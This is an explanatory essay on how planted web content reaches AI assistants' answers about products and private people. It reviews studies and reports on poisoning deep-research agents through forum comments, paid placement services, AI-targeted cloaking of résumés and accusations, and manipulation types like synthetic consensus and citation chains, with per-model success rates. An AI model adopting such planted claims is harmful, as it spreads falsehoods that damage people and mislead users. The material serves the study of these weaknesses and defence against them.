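NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. The researchers took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies since December 2025, and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. In July, they put all 30 questions to six chatbots. On average, the chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time, and they left a falsehood wholly unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did.

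The AI summaries above search results were less reliable. They debunked most of the falsehoods but left them unchallenged more often than the ordinary links did. Google's summaries usually debunked the claims, while Bing's usually failed to. Google objected that people rarely ask such questions and that many "failed" answers still offered useful context. Some did, but sometimes where a reader might miss it. For example, Meta AI attributed one false story to a French magazine that had never published it, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

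An earlier dispute was about why chatbots sometimes repeat propaganda. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots repeated claims from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, in a third of answers. NewsGuard suspected "grooming", or flooding the web with false claims so that they end up in training data or search results. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network had published more than 3.6 million articles in a year.

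Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, thought data voids were a better explanation. They put 13 questions to four chatbots repeatedly, from Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. They reasoned that if flooding worked, chatbots should cite Pravda on all kinds of questions. None of the 96 answers to broad questions, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, cited it. Pravda citations appeared in 14 of the 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions and 20 of the 160 answers to narrow questions modelled on individual Pravda stories.

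The pattern fits the void theory, but it rests on only three broad questions, and Microsoft's Copilot produced 28 of the 34 citations. Both explanations can also be true, since flooding the web is one way to fill voids. Lawfare argues that both happen, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out a campaign aimed at particular gaps. The dispute hardly matters for a private person. Despite the Pravda network's millions of articles, only four of the 416 answers used one of its links to support a false claim, while Germain needed one article and a day. The tests differ too much for a strict comparison, but someone attacking an unknown person is in a position much more like Germain's than the network's.

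### Does a missing rebuttal explain the difference?

An obvious explanation is that claims about unknown people, unlike famous falsehoods, have no rebuttals. The NPR test included only stories that NewsGuard had already fact-checked. NPR cites a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when reliable sources are scarce and questionable ones are common. A single rebuttal can be enough. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that chatbots had found and summarised a debunking that existed only in Turkish.

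Rebuttals can't be the whole explanation, however. Claude declined to repeat the hot-dog ranking when nobody had debunked it. In Alyukov and colleagues' test, most answers about the narrowest stories didn't endorse them, although nobody had publicly debunked those either.

A lack of reports can be evidence against a claim, but how strong that evidence is depends on how likely the event was to be reported. One of the narrow questions was whether a Russian missile had killed NATO generals in the Ukrainian city of Sumy. Suppose there is a 99% chance that mainstream media would have reported such an event if it had happened. Finding no reports then cuts the odds that it happened by a factor of about 100. But if a tenant left without paying the rent, the chance that anyone else has written about it may be 1%, so finding nothing reduces the odds by only about 1%. An assistant that sensibly distrusts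 uncorroborated stories about world events therefore learns almost nothing from the lack of corroboration here, though it can still point out that the only source is an anonymous post.

Propaganda also tends to come from outlets that researchers have already identified. In the NPR test, ChatGPT warned that some figures about a petition in Taiwan seemed to come from Chinese state media. A new blog with one post about a tenant has no reputation that an assistant or its user could check.

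The tenant could publish a denial, but that would put another page on the web with the accusation next to their name. Golebiewski and boyd warn that even headlines meant to deny a rumour can spread it, and the hot-dog story is a small example. Katie Notopoulos, a Business Insider reporter, published her own article naming herself the champion of a later contest, but the AI tool still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because other pages had repeated his claim by then, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false.

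## How easily does newly published text reach an assistant's answer?

A new page about a private person may have little competition, but it cannot affect an assistant's answer until a search returns it. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, separate this step from what the model does afterwards with a short formula:

Pr[mention] = Pr[exposure] × Pr[mention | exposure]

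The chance that an answer mentions a planted claim is the chance that the planted text reaches the model, multiplied by the chance that the model mentions the claim once it has the text. Suppose 100 recruiters ask about the same applicant. The planted page reaches the model in 40 of these cases, and the model mentions the claim in half of those, so 20 recruiters read it. A reported success rate of 50% would describe only the 40 searches that returned the page.

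The formula holds only if the claim has no other way into the answer. The experiments met this condition. They promoted things that did not exist, and no answer mentioned one of them without exposure. The condition is less certain to hold for an accusation, which other sites may have copied or the model may produce by confusing two people. An answer can also mention an accusation without adopting it, for example by repeating it and calling it baseless.

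### One comment on a page that agents already read

Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech suspected that deep-research agents keep returning to the same few pages. They put 176 questions to three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, which all used Google results and a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini. The questions formed 11 clusters, each covering one topic in many wordings. Topics included cancelling an internet contract, finding brunch in Detroit and choosing a dating app for divorced men over 50.

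Between 17% and 23% of the addresses the agents retrieved led to user-generated content, meaning pages that ordinary account holders can write or edit, such as forum threads and wikis. More than half of these were on Reddit. The agents also retrieved the same pages repeatedly. OmniThink, for example, retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions in a cluster comparing two vacuum cleaners. Someone who adds a comment to such a page does not need to guess how users will word their questions.

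The researchers did not want to mislead real users, so they did not change any live web pages. Instead, their software intercepted search results before they reached the agent. Whenever the results included the chosen page, the software added about 13 words to that page's snippet, recommending an invented restaurant, app or service. In a second test, they gave the agents whole Reddit threads with about 130 words added at the end, and targeted three pages per topic instead of one. In a third, they asked Co-STORM 460 questions about medical supplements, adapted from Reddit posts, and planted a recommendation for a nonexistent compound.

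| Test | Agent | Exposure | Mention when exposed | Mention in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altered snippet | Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| One altered snippet | STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| One altered snippet | OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |
| Three altered threads | Co-STORM | 36% | 53% | 19% |
| Three altered threads | STORM | 76% | 41% | 31% |
| Three altered threads | OmniThink | 62% | 30% | 18% |
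| Supplement questions | Co-STORM | 22% | 46% | 10% |

According to the paper's abstract, 38–51% of generated reports cite the planted text. The table shows that this is the rate of mentions among runs where the search returned the altered snippet. Across all runs, the rate was 22–37%.

Co-STORM's results suggest that exposure is the harder step. Exposure fell from 61% in the first test to 22% in the supplement, where the questions were more varied, so one page was less likely to come up for many of them. The chance of a mention after exposure hardly changed. In the test with whole threads, the added text was at most 4% of the retrieved words, but the agents still mentioned the invented product in 30–53% of exposed runs.

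The topic affected both terms. The agents found so few recurring forum pages about muscle-building and weight-loss supplements that there were almost none for the attack to use. Every agent mentioned an invented roadside-assistance company in at least 45% of exposed runs, but none mentioned an invented cryptocurrency in more than 30%. Zhang and colleagues guess that the model was more sceptical of an unknown coin. An accusation might meet more or less scepticism than either of these.

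A real attacker would probably get less exposure than the table suggests. The software added the words as soon as the page came up. A real comment has to get past the forum's moderators, and the search engine has to read the page again. Then either the search engine has to pick that comment for its snippet or the agent has to read far enough down the thread to reach it. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many comments would get through. They did learn that people were already trying something similar, because moderators of a Reddit forum about supplements tightened their rules after an early version of the paper came out.

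Researchers could not test planted text on commercial agents without putting it on the live web, so they only counted the agents' citations. User-generated pages made up 12% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only 3 of 748 (0.4%) from OpenAI's deep research product. OpenAI's agent may retrieve few such pages, or it may read them without citing them. If it rarely retrieves them, a planted forum comment would be much less likely to reach a recruiter who uses that agent.

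### Why the site matters more than the number of pages

For *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), most of them at Fudan University in Shanghai, published text on the live web. They first checked which sites assistants cite. They put 120 questions to ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Perplexity, Grok and six Chinese assistants, and collected 17,211 citations. Some assistants relied heavily on a few sites. The 20 most-cited sites supplied 71% of the citations from Baidu's Wenxin, but only 21% of DeepSeek's.

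The researchers then tried to open accounts and post on 22 sites linked to these citations. On 15 of them, a new user faced low or moderate barriers to both. Most reviewed posts within minutes or with no visible delay. Reddit was one of the harder sites because many of its communities require a record of well-received posts and are strict about deleting posts.

In April 2026, the team published 27 articles on nine sites that the assistants often cited. The articles covered an invented engineering concept called the Cactus Gravity Protocol, an invented keyboard, and whether AI will replace junior programmers. Each article contained made-up names and figures that the team could recognise if they appeared in an answer. The team questioned all ten assistants every day for a week.

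| Topic | Assistants that cited an article | Answers citing an article, from first citation onwards | Answers repeating a made-up detail, from first citation onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Opinion about programmers | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |

Eight assistants cited the invented concept. Southern (2026) points out in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that they included all four aimed at the English-language web. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen did not cite it.

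The percentages in the table are conditional, like the 38–51% from Cornell Tech. They cover only the answers an assistant gave from the day it first cited an article, and they exclude assistants that never cited one. Over the whole week and all three topics, 17.5% of answers cited an article and 7.5% repeated a made-up detail. For the invented concept alone, the whole-week citation rate works out to just under 40%.

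Citations are an imperfect measure of exposure. An assistant can read a page without citing it, and outsiders cannot see what it retrieved, so true exposure may have been higher. An assistant can also cite a page but use little of it. Perplexity cited an article about the invented concept in 13 of 35 answers after its first citation but repeated none of the made-up details.

The opinion topic probably did worse because much had already been written about it. The keyboard's result is harder to explain, since the keyboard was as new to the web as the concept. However, its questions were about choosing a product, and pages about real keyboards can answer those too. Liu and colleagues did not isolate the cause. A question about a named person seems closer to one about a named concept than to a request for shopping advice.

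The team repeated the test with ten more invented topics, mostly everyday things such as a snack shop, a toy and a television programme. They published three articles on each, and assistants cited or drew on the articles for nine of the ten. Of 2,100 answers, 32% cited an article. The exception was a scented storage box, whose name the assistants seem to have misread or rewritten. Assistants could presumably make the same mistake with an unusual personal name, which would accidentally keep planted claims about that person out of their answers.

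Two further experiments compared the choice of site with the number of articles. In the first, the researchers wrote matched pairs of articles about five obscure travel destinations. They put one article from each pair on a site that assistants often cited and the other on a site that they rarely or never cited. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited site appeared in an answer first. In the second experiment, the researchers kept adding articles to the less-cited site. In the best case, an assistant cited one after 20 articles had been added. In the worst, assistants had cited none of the 40 articles on a self-hosted WordPress site after a week.

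The second experiment used between 1 and 20 articles per topic, all on one often-cited site, the Chinese portal Sohu. Total citations rose about fivefold, from 24 for the topic with one article to 128 for the topic with 20. Each article count was tested with a different invented topic, so the size of the increase is only a rough guide to the effect of adding articles.

The researchers could only observe the assistants from outside, but how search works suggests an explanation. A page has to be in the search index before an assistant can find it. Search engines visit large, established sites often and tend to rank their pages well, but they may take weeks to find a new site or never list it. If search never returns a site's pages, publishing 40 of them provides no more exposure than publishing one. Extra articles on a large, established site help, but they partly compete with each other for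 the same few places in the answer.

A personal website can still work. The BBC reporter planted his hot-dog hoax on his own site, which by his account in Scientific American doesn't get much traffic. But his site already existed and no other pages competed with his claim, while the travel articles described real places that other pages covered. Guerra and colleagues' test of data voids also suggests that indexing is the main obstacle for new sites.

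The best site for planting a claim depends on which assistant the reader uses. Baidu's own sites made up 24% of Wenxin's citations, about 14 times their share for the other assistants. An applicant who checks their own name in ChatGPT could therefore find nothing wrong while a recruiter using another assistant reads an accusation.

Doubao, an assistant from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, cited the invented concept on the first day, while citations by ChatGPT and Wenxin built up over several days. The team deleted all 27 articles after 11 days, and Doubao was still citing some of them when the measurements ended four days later.

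### Paying for a place in the answer

Companies already sell this kind of placement as generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means writing and placing content so that AI assistants cite or repeat it. Much of it is ordinary marketing for real products. Liu and colleagues found 13 providers, with advertised entry prices from $280 a year to $2,500 a month. Many monitor assistants' answers about a client and rewrite the client's material, and some also post it across several sites.

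The team then bought one seller's cheapest option, for $14, to promote an invented research technique. Within 28 minutes of payment, the seller had published 13 posts on five Chinese sites. An hour after that, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated made-up terms that no assistant had used before the purchase. The posts came from accounts that had covered unrelated commercial subjects, so the seller did not have to build up new accounts.

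One purchase shows that this can happen, but not how often it does. The sellers also choose how to report their own success. According to *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈*, a 2026 article in the newspaper Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报), a seller typically asks the assistants about a brand before and after the campaign, and treats the job as done if the brand now appears. Assistants' answers vary from one time to the next, so comparing a few from before and after could easily make a campaign look more effective than it was.

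Beijing Youth Daily also found that the trade continued after a March 2026 exposé in China showed that assistants were recommending an invented smart wristband. By June, providers were describing their work in more respectable terms, such as improving how accurately models understand a brand. Their most eager customers included small and new brands, which assistants would otherwise be unlikely to mention.

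These sellers advertise to companies that want praise, and Liu and colleagues did not ask anyone to publish an accusation. But when Bhalerao and McCoy contacted removal services, they found that not all reputation businesses refuse such work. Publishing is also far cheaper than removal. The $14 bought 13 posts, while the services that gave Bhalerao and McCoy a price wanted about $2,000 or more to delete one.

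### From products to people

None of these experiments planted an accusation against a real person. Liu and colleagues ruled out claims about identifiable people on ethical grounds, and Zhang and colleagues promoted only invented products and services. Their findings about where to publish probably apply to accusations too, because a site's standing affects search results whatever the page says. One post on a site that assistants often cite is likely to do more damage than dozens of posts on an unknown blog.

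The percentages are much less likely to carry over, and it is hard to know whether they would rise or fall. A recruiter's question contains the applicant's name, and a planted page can have the same name in its title, which should make exposure more likely than it was for the keyboard. But the Cornell Tech attack depended on finding a page that agents already retrieved, and few tenants already have a forum thread about them. Moderators may also remove an accusation against a named private person faster than a restaurant tip, though neither study tested that.

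The closest figure for real accusations comes from ordinary search. Krolik and Hill found complaint-site posts on the first page of results for roughly a third of the people they looked up. Everyone they looked up already had at least one post about them, so the figure is close to Pr[exposure] in the formula. An assistant that read every result on the first page would have seen a post for about one in three of these people.

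The rate could be lower for an assistant that opens only some of the results, or higher for one that sends several queries. Search engines have also changed since the reporters published in 2021. Still, a third is a more relevant starting point for a private person than the 57–76% that Zhang and colleagues measured for forum pages they had chosen because agents often retrieved them. No similar count seems to exist for assistants yet.

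### Pages that only an AI sees

A site can also hide planted text from people through cloaking, which means sending different versions of a page to different visitors. Websites have long used cloaking to deceive search engines. It works on AI assistants because their software normally includes its name when it requests a page, so the site can send it the version with the planted text.

SPLX's *OpenAI's new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) describes two tests from October of that year. In the first, SPLX built a website for an invented designer. Human visitors saw an ordinary portfolio, but AI crawlers received a profile that accused her of sabotaging products and breaking ethical rules. Atlas, which has ChatGPT built in, and other AI tools repeated the accusations.

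The second test used five invented job candidates, each with a résumé on a separate page. One candidate's page gave AI crawlers a version with grander job titles and achievements. Atlas scored her 88 out of 100 and ranked her first. When the same model received the résumés that people would see, it scored her 26 and ranked her last. The other four candidates' scores did not change.

A recruiter who checked such an answer by clicking its link would probably blame the assistant and not suspect the site. An SPLX engineer told CyberScoop that the user sees the normal page, so the answer "feels like a hallucination" (*OpenAI's Atlas browser — and others — can be tricked by manipulated web content*). In the résumé test, the recruiter might not notice a problem.

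SPLX sells security products for AI systems, and its article ends with an invitation to contact the company, so it benefits if the danger looks serious. It published only one set of scores for each version of the résumés, so readers can't tell how much the scores would vary if Atlas repeated the task. More importantly, both tests directed the assistant to pages that SPLX had prepared. They show what can happen once an assistant reads such a page, but not whether an ordinary search for a person's name would find it.

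Cloaking also requires control of the website. Someone who posts on Reddit cannot choose what Reddit sends to ChatGPT, so an attacker would need their own site, which might go unnoticed like the WordPress site in the Fudan study. The résumé test is more realistic in this respect, because applicants often have their own websites and give employers the address. They could use cloaking to improve an assistant's answer about themselves.

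Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, tested popular websites for cloaking in October 2026. They requested the same pages as an ordinary browser and as various AI crawlers, and repeated the browser requests to measure how much each page changed on its own. Of 4,705 sites, between 3% and 5% sent an AI crawler different content. Most of the differences were harmless, and an unknown bot with no connection to AI received altered pages almost as often.

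Only four sites sent AI crawlers, but not browsers, text addressed to AI systems. Three were technical documentation sites, and the fourth was a news publisher that inserted a bank's sponsored text. None of the text attacked a person. This is reassuring about large sites, but someone who wanted to smear a private individual would more likely use a small one. The researchers also could not imitate a company's verified crawler, so they may have missed sites that send special content only to the real one.

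The researchers found that sites refuse AI crawlers much more often than they deceive them. About 21% of the sites refused a program that identified itself as ChatGPT's but sent a page to an otherwise identical browser. This figure overstates the problem for the largest assistants, because many sites were rejecting an identity they could not verify. Anthropic's real crawler received 77% of a sample of pages that sites had refused to the researchers' imitation of it.

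A site's refusal to admit AI crawlers can still increase the influence of a planted page. Suppose a search finds three genuine pages about an applicant and one malicious one. The malicious page is a quarter of what the assistant reads if it can open all four, but half if two of the genuine sites refuse it. News sites refused AI crawlers about twice as often as software and documentation sites did, so a missing page could well be a newspaper article that clears the applicant's name.

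## What do assistants do with a damaging claim once they have found it?

A planted accusation does the most damage when an assistant states it as fact, but a recruiter may still turn the applicant down if the assistant presents it as an unsupported allegation. Nobody seems to have published a large test of planted accusations against people, real or invented. The evidence comes from one small test on an invented man and from tests involving products, brands and harmless biographical facts.

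### An invented man with a bad reputation

The marketing agency Reboot Online ran the closest test. It invented a man called Fred Brazeal and checked that neither Google nor the main AI models had any information about him. According to Sissons, in *Negative GEO experiment*, the agency then published false profiles of him on a few established third-party sites, accusing him of manipulative marketing practices and mentioning legal action and a whistleblower. A tracking tool asked 11 models the same questions about him several times a day, and the agency monitored the answers for months.

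Only Perplexity and ChatGPT cited the pages, starting several weeks after publication. Perplexity came close to adopting the allegations, working them into its profile of Brazeal with softening phrases such as "is reported as". ChatGPT repeated them too, but it questioned the sites' credibility and said that no reliable outlet supported the claims. The other nine models never mentioned Brazeal.

The test used only one persona, and the agency that ran it sells services that help brands appear in AI answers. The agency published screenshots but no counts of responses, so readers can't tell how often Perplexity hedged or whether ChatGPT ever failed to hedge. The other nine did not mention the claims, but they may have read the pages and ignored them or never found them. Brazeal also had no genuine pages, whereas most applicants have a few.

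ChatGPT's caution may also depend on how it reaches a page. The ChatGPT-based Atlas browser repeated SPLX's accusations against an invented designer when it was sent directly to the page containing them.

### Thirteen models and a planted recommendation

*SafeSearch* (2025) found that AI search agents were highly vulnerable to unreliable results in 300 test cases that included misinformation. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at which kinds of manipulation work. Its test, SearchGEO, has 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each question, an imagined attacker wants the assistant to recommend a particular product or service.

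When a model searched, the researchers' software returned real Google results but replaced up to three of them with planted ones. The planted material always reached the model, so SearchGEO measures only what happens after exposure. Its attack success rate is the share of test cases in which another language model judged that the answer endorsed the attacker's claim.

The researchers tried five kinds of manipulation:

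- hidden text that software reads but visitors don't see, worded either as orders to the assistant or as evidence;
- a search snippet that makes a claim missing from the page itself;
- one page that poses as an authoritative institution;
- synthetic consensus, meaning several pages made by one party that look like independent sources in agreement;
- a citation chain, in which a review cites a supposed authority and a forum post cites both.

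Each of the 13 models was tested on 308 cases, with two versions of the hidden text and one clean run for comparison. The table gives attack success rates for five of the models and the average for all 13.

| Manipulation | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Average of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden orders | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0.3% |
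| Hidden "evidence" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 18% | 2% |
| Misleading snippet | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| False authority | 0% | 0% | 18% | 18% | 27% | 14% |
| Synthetic consensus | 0% | 2% | 27% | 52% | 73% | 25% |
| Citation chain | 0% | 2% | 30% | 50% | 66% | 37% |
| All attacks | 0.0% | 0.8% | 12.5% | 21.2% | 31.4% | 13.4% |

The technical tricks rarely worked, but readable pages that gave the model false evidence often did. This is a concern for private individuals, because an accusation in plain English needs no hidden text. Results also varied greatly between models, even those from the same company. Claude Haiku 4.5, which is smaller and cheaper than Claude Sonnet 4.6, endorsed the attacker's product in an eighth of the attacked cases, while Sonnet never did. A recruiter on a free plan may not know which model they are using.

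The two most resistant models seem to have resisted for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the planted results as possibly coordinated and answered from the other results. GPT-5.4-mini searched only 1.4 times per case on average, and the researchers think it relied on what it had learned in training. That would protect a well-known brand but not an applicant who doesn't appear in the training data.

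A smaller follow-up supports this reading. The researchers asked for recommendations of "skills", which are add-ons for AI agents, and planted three pages that agreed on a skill that did not exist. GPT-5.4-mini recommended the invented skill in 17 of 18 cases, and the larger GPT-5.5 did so in 16. In the main test, synthetic consensus had fooled GPT-5.4-mini in only 2% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the invented skill, though it also rejected some genuine software. The follow-up differed from the main test in other ways, including the subject, but a model that resists false claims about familiar kinds of product may not resist them about an unfamiliar name.

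The percentages don't apply directly to people. In most of SearchGEO, the model could recommend a well-known product instead of the planted one, while a question about an applicant has only one subject, which would make the model more likely to adopt a planted claim. But companies may train their models to be more careful with accusations than with shopping advice, which would make adoption less likely. SearchGEO's results for cryptic new products can't show which effect is larger.

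### What a model treats as evidence

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models pairs of real web paragraphs with opposite answers to a contested question, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They then checked which paragraph each answer agreed with. Relevance to the question mattered most. Models agreed with a paragraph substantially more often when the researchers added an opening line saying that it was about the question. Scientific references, which people tend to find persuasive, made little difference or made agreement slightly less likely.

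Those models, which include GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, are old now, and they saw the text without the site's name. Still, an accusation is highly relevant to a question about the person it names, probably more relevant than that person's ordinary pages.

In later experiments, researchers told models where the text came from. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, two conflicting claims about a fictional person or thing, each with an invented source. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and both over individuals and social media accounts. This could help an applicant who has a court record that contradicts a forum post, but most people have no such document, because courts and newspapers rarely publish statements that somebody did nothing wrong.

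Source labels are also easy to fake. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models weighed evidence differently depending on its claimed source, even when nothing in the conversation authenticated that source. SearchGEO's false authorities relied on the same weakness and succeeded in 14% of cases.

A model can also identify the more reliable source and then ignore that reliability when choosing which account to support. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models written scenarios in which two sources disagreed and one had a better record of accuracy. They asked each model which source was more reliable and, in a separate conversation, which account it supported. They then swapped the sources' accuracy records to see whether the model's choice changed. They also measured how much it mattered whether reports came from separate observations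 or a shared one.

| Model | Identified the more reliable source | Change in choices when the records were swapped | Effect of independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 1 point |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88 points | 27 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points | 55 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points | 70 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 0.4 points |

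All six assistants identified the source with the better record, but that record determined every choice for GPT-6 Sol and none for Qwen3.8-27B. A recruiter who asks an assistant whether a complaint site is trustworthy may therefore get a sensible answer based on a judgment that had no effect on the profile she has just read. Asking which page most affected the profile may not help either. In Naphade (2026), *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Llama 3.1 70B identified the document that had most affected its answer for only 26% of questions.

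Specific detail also seems to help a false claim. In *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* (2025), Mateusz Makosiewicz of the search-marketing company Ahrefs describes inventing a luxury paperweight brand and giving it a website with an official FAQ. He then planted three false accounts that contradicted the website and each other. He asked eight AI products 56 questions, many of them built on false premises.

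The most effective planted source was a fake investigative article that debunked some obvious lies about the brand and then introduced new ones. Gemini, Grok, Perplexity, Copilot and Google's AI Mode all relied on it over the official page. Gemini and Perplexity repeated planted claims in 37–39% of their answers, while two versions of ChatGPT did so in under 7% and cited the official page in 84%. Claude repeated none of the lies, but only because it kept answering that the brand did not exist.

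Makosiewicz scored the answers himself, and Ahrefs sells software for monitoring brands, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The test is still relevant to accusations because the false accounts were more detailed than the true one. They gave exact production numbers, which he had declined to publish on his official page. Someone falsely accused of cheating a landlord has a similar problem, because an invented story can include dates and sums of money, but an honest denial may have nothing to add beyond "this never happened".

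### When the model has no memory of the person

Studies of what models do when retrieved text contradicts something they learned in training have produced seemingly inconsistent results. Models kept their remembered answer 47% of the time in an experiment by Longpre and colleagues (2021), but followed the supplied text 96% of the time in one by Xie and colleagues (2024). *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes the difference to the supplied text, which was a passage with names swapped in the first experiment and fluent text written to support the false answer in the second.

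Newer models can also follow text that contradicts their memory. The same comparison reports that GPT-5.2 answered 89% of questions correctly from memory, but only 34% when it also received plausible text that contradicted its memory. *Task Matters* (2025) found that less plausible text had less effect. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) found that models also followed contradictory text less often on facts that change over time or that people dispute.

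This resistance doesn't protect private individuals, because it requires the model to have learned something about them. The model's general expectations might even make a false accusation more believable. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that models adopted an outside source's errors more often when the errors matched an answer the model already considered likely. A model could presumably be more likely to accept a false claim that an accountant embezzled money than one that the accountant stole a tractor.

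Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested statements about people who did not exist. They showed four models 80 false statements, either alone or with one or more invented news reports, and asked whether each was true. Without a report, the models accepted at most 1% of the statements. With one report, Llama 3.2 accepted 6%, Microsoft's phi4 21%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 93%.

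The models accepted true and false statements about invented people at nearly the same rates, where "true" means true in the invented world the researchers had set up. The models knew nothing about these people beyond the reports, and a false report looked just like a true one. A recruiter faces the same problem when an assistant finds one post about an applicant.

Two features of the test probably made the models accept claims more readily than an assistant would. The statements were biographical facts, such as where somebody was born, which give little reason for suspicion. The models also had to answer "true" or "false". When the researchers added "unsure" as an option, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it for 89% of the statements that had one report and called 11% true. An assistant writing a paragraph about an applicant can also express uncertainty, but it doesn't have to.

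Safety tests for *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open model, included "private person defamation". Testers tried to get the model to invent lawsuits or false biographies, and it mostly refused or added disclaimers. But the tests only covered claims the model made up itself. Recognising that somebody else has invented a lawsuit and written it up as news is harder than refusing to invent one.

### Three reports or three copies

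When several pages make the same accusation, their number matters less than whether their authors learned of it separately. Suppose a recruiter starts with a 1% chance that an applicant has defrauded an employer. Suppose also that a report of fraud is five times as likely to appear if the applicant did it as if the applicant did not. That factor of five is the report's likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule multiplies the initial odds by the likelihood ratio of each independent report:

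odds after the reports = odds before × 5 × 5 × 5 …

A chance of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. If a report has a likelihood ratio of 5, it raises the odds to 5 to 99, or about 5%. Three such reports, if independent, raise them to 125 to 99, or about 56%. But if the second and third are copies of the first, they would exist whether or not the accusation was true, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance stays at about 5%.

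Many real cases lie in between, for example when three former colleagues each know something but have also talked to each other. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives a standard formula for such cases. If the errors in *k* reports have a correlation of ρ, the reports are worth *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ] independent ones. Three reports with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.5. The formula assumes normally distributed errors, so it is only a rough guide for accusations.

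| What the recruiter has | Worth in independent reports | Chance that the accusation is true |
|---|---|---|
| No reports | 0 | 1% |
| One report | 1 | 5% |
| Three copies of one report | 1 | 5% |
| Three reports with a correlation of 0.5 | 1.5 | 10% |
| Two independent reports | 2 | 20% |
| Three independent reports | 3 | 56% |

A likelihood ratio of five is high for an anonymous post, because someone with a grudge may post the same thing whether or not it is true. If people were accused at the same rate whether or not the accusation was true, the ratio would be 1, and no number of posts would help the recruiter judge the claim. Copying is also common, both on complaint sites and in ordinary news, where Metales and colleagues found that 19% of 200,000 articles had a near-copy at another outlet.

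Their experiment shows how models responded to such copies. The table gives the share of false statements about invented people that each model accepted.

| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
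| Three reworded reports from three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

For the two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, copies of a report at three outlets had much the same effect as confirmations. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost everything after one report, so copies could barely raise its acceptance further. Gemini 2.5 Pro was less affected by identical copies but accepted every statement when the three reports used different wording. Different wording is poor evidence that reports are independent, now that a language model can reword a post in seconds.

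Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that consistently acted on the note that the reports shared a source. But it then accepted fewer statements than the 64% it had accepted with a single unlabelled report, and it rejected the true ones too. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the reports, since counting them as one report would have brought its acceptance rate back to 64%.

SearchGEO found a similar effect on Gemini 3 Flash. The attack succeeded in 39% of cases when its synthetic consensus had one source, 55% with two seemingly distinct sources and 77% with three. Repeating one institutional source made no clear difference, and neither did moving the planted pages up or down the results. The researchers had made all the sources, so three pages deserved no more weight than one.

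Two other experiments seem to contradict the finding that repetition doesn't matter. Naphade gave four models documents that contradicted their initial answers to yes-or-no questions. Paraphrases of one document changed 70–77% of the answers, compared with 63–68% for distinct documents. Schuster and colleagues found that showing models the same table twice, both times under one social media account's name, could outweigh a government source. When they showed the table once and listed two accounts above it, the models mostly stuck with the government source.

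The experiments differed in design. Naphade removed site names, so a paraphrase could easily pass for a separate document. Schuster and colleagues tested older open models and made them choose between two answers. SearchGEO repeated a recognisable source to one newer model that could write a free answer and search again. It therefore seems likely that plain repetition has become less effective on at least some newer models, while repeating a claim across different sites and in different wording still works. Complaint sites can easily produce this varied repetition because their posts are copied and resubmitted.

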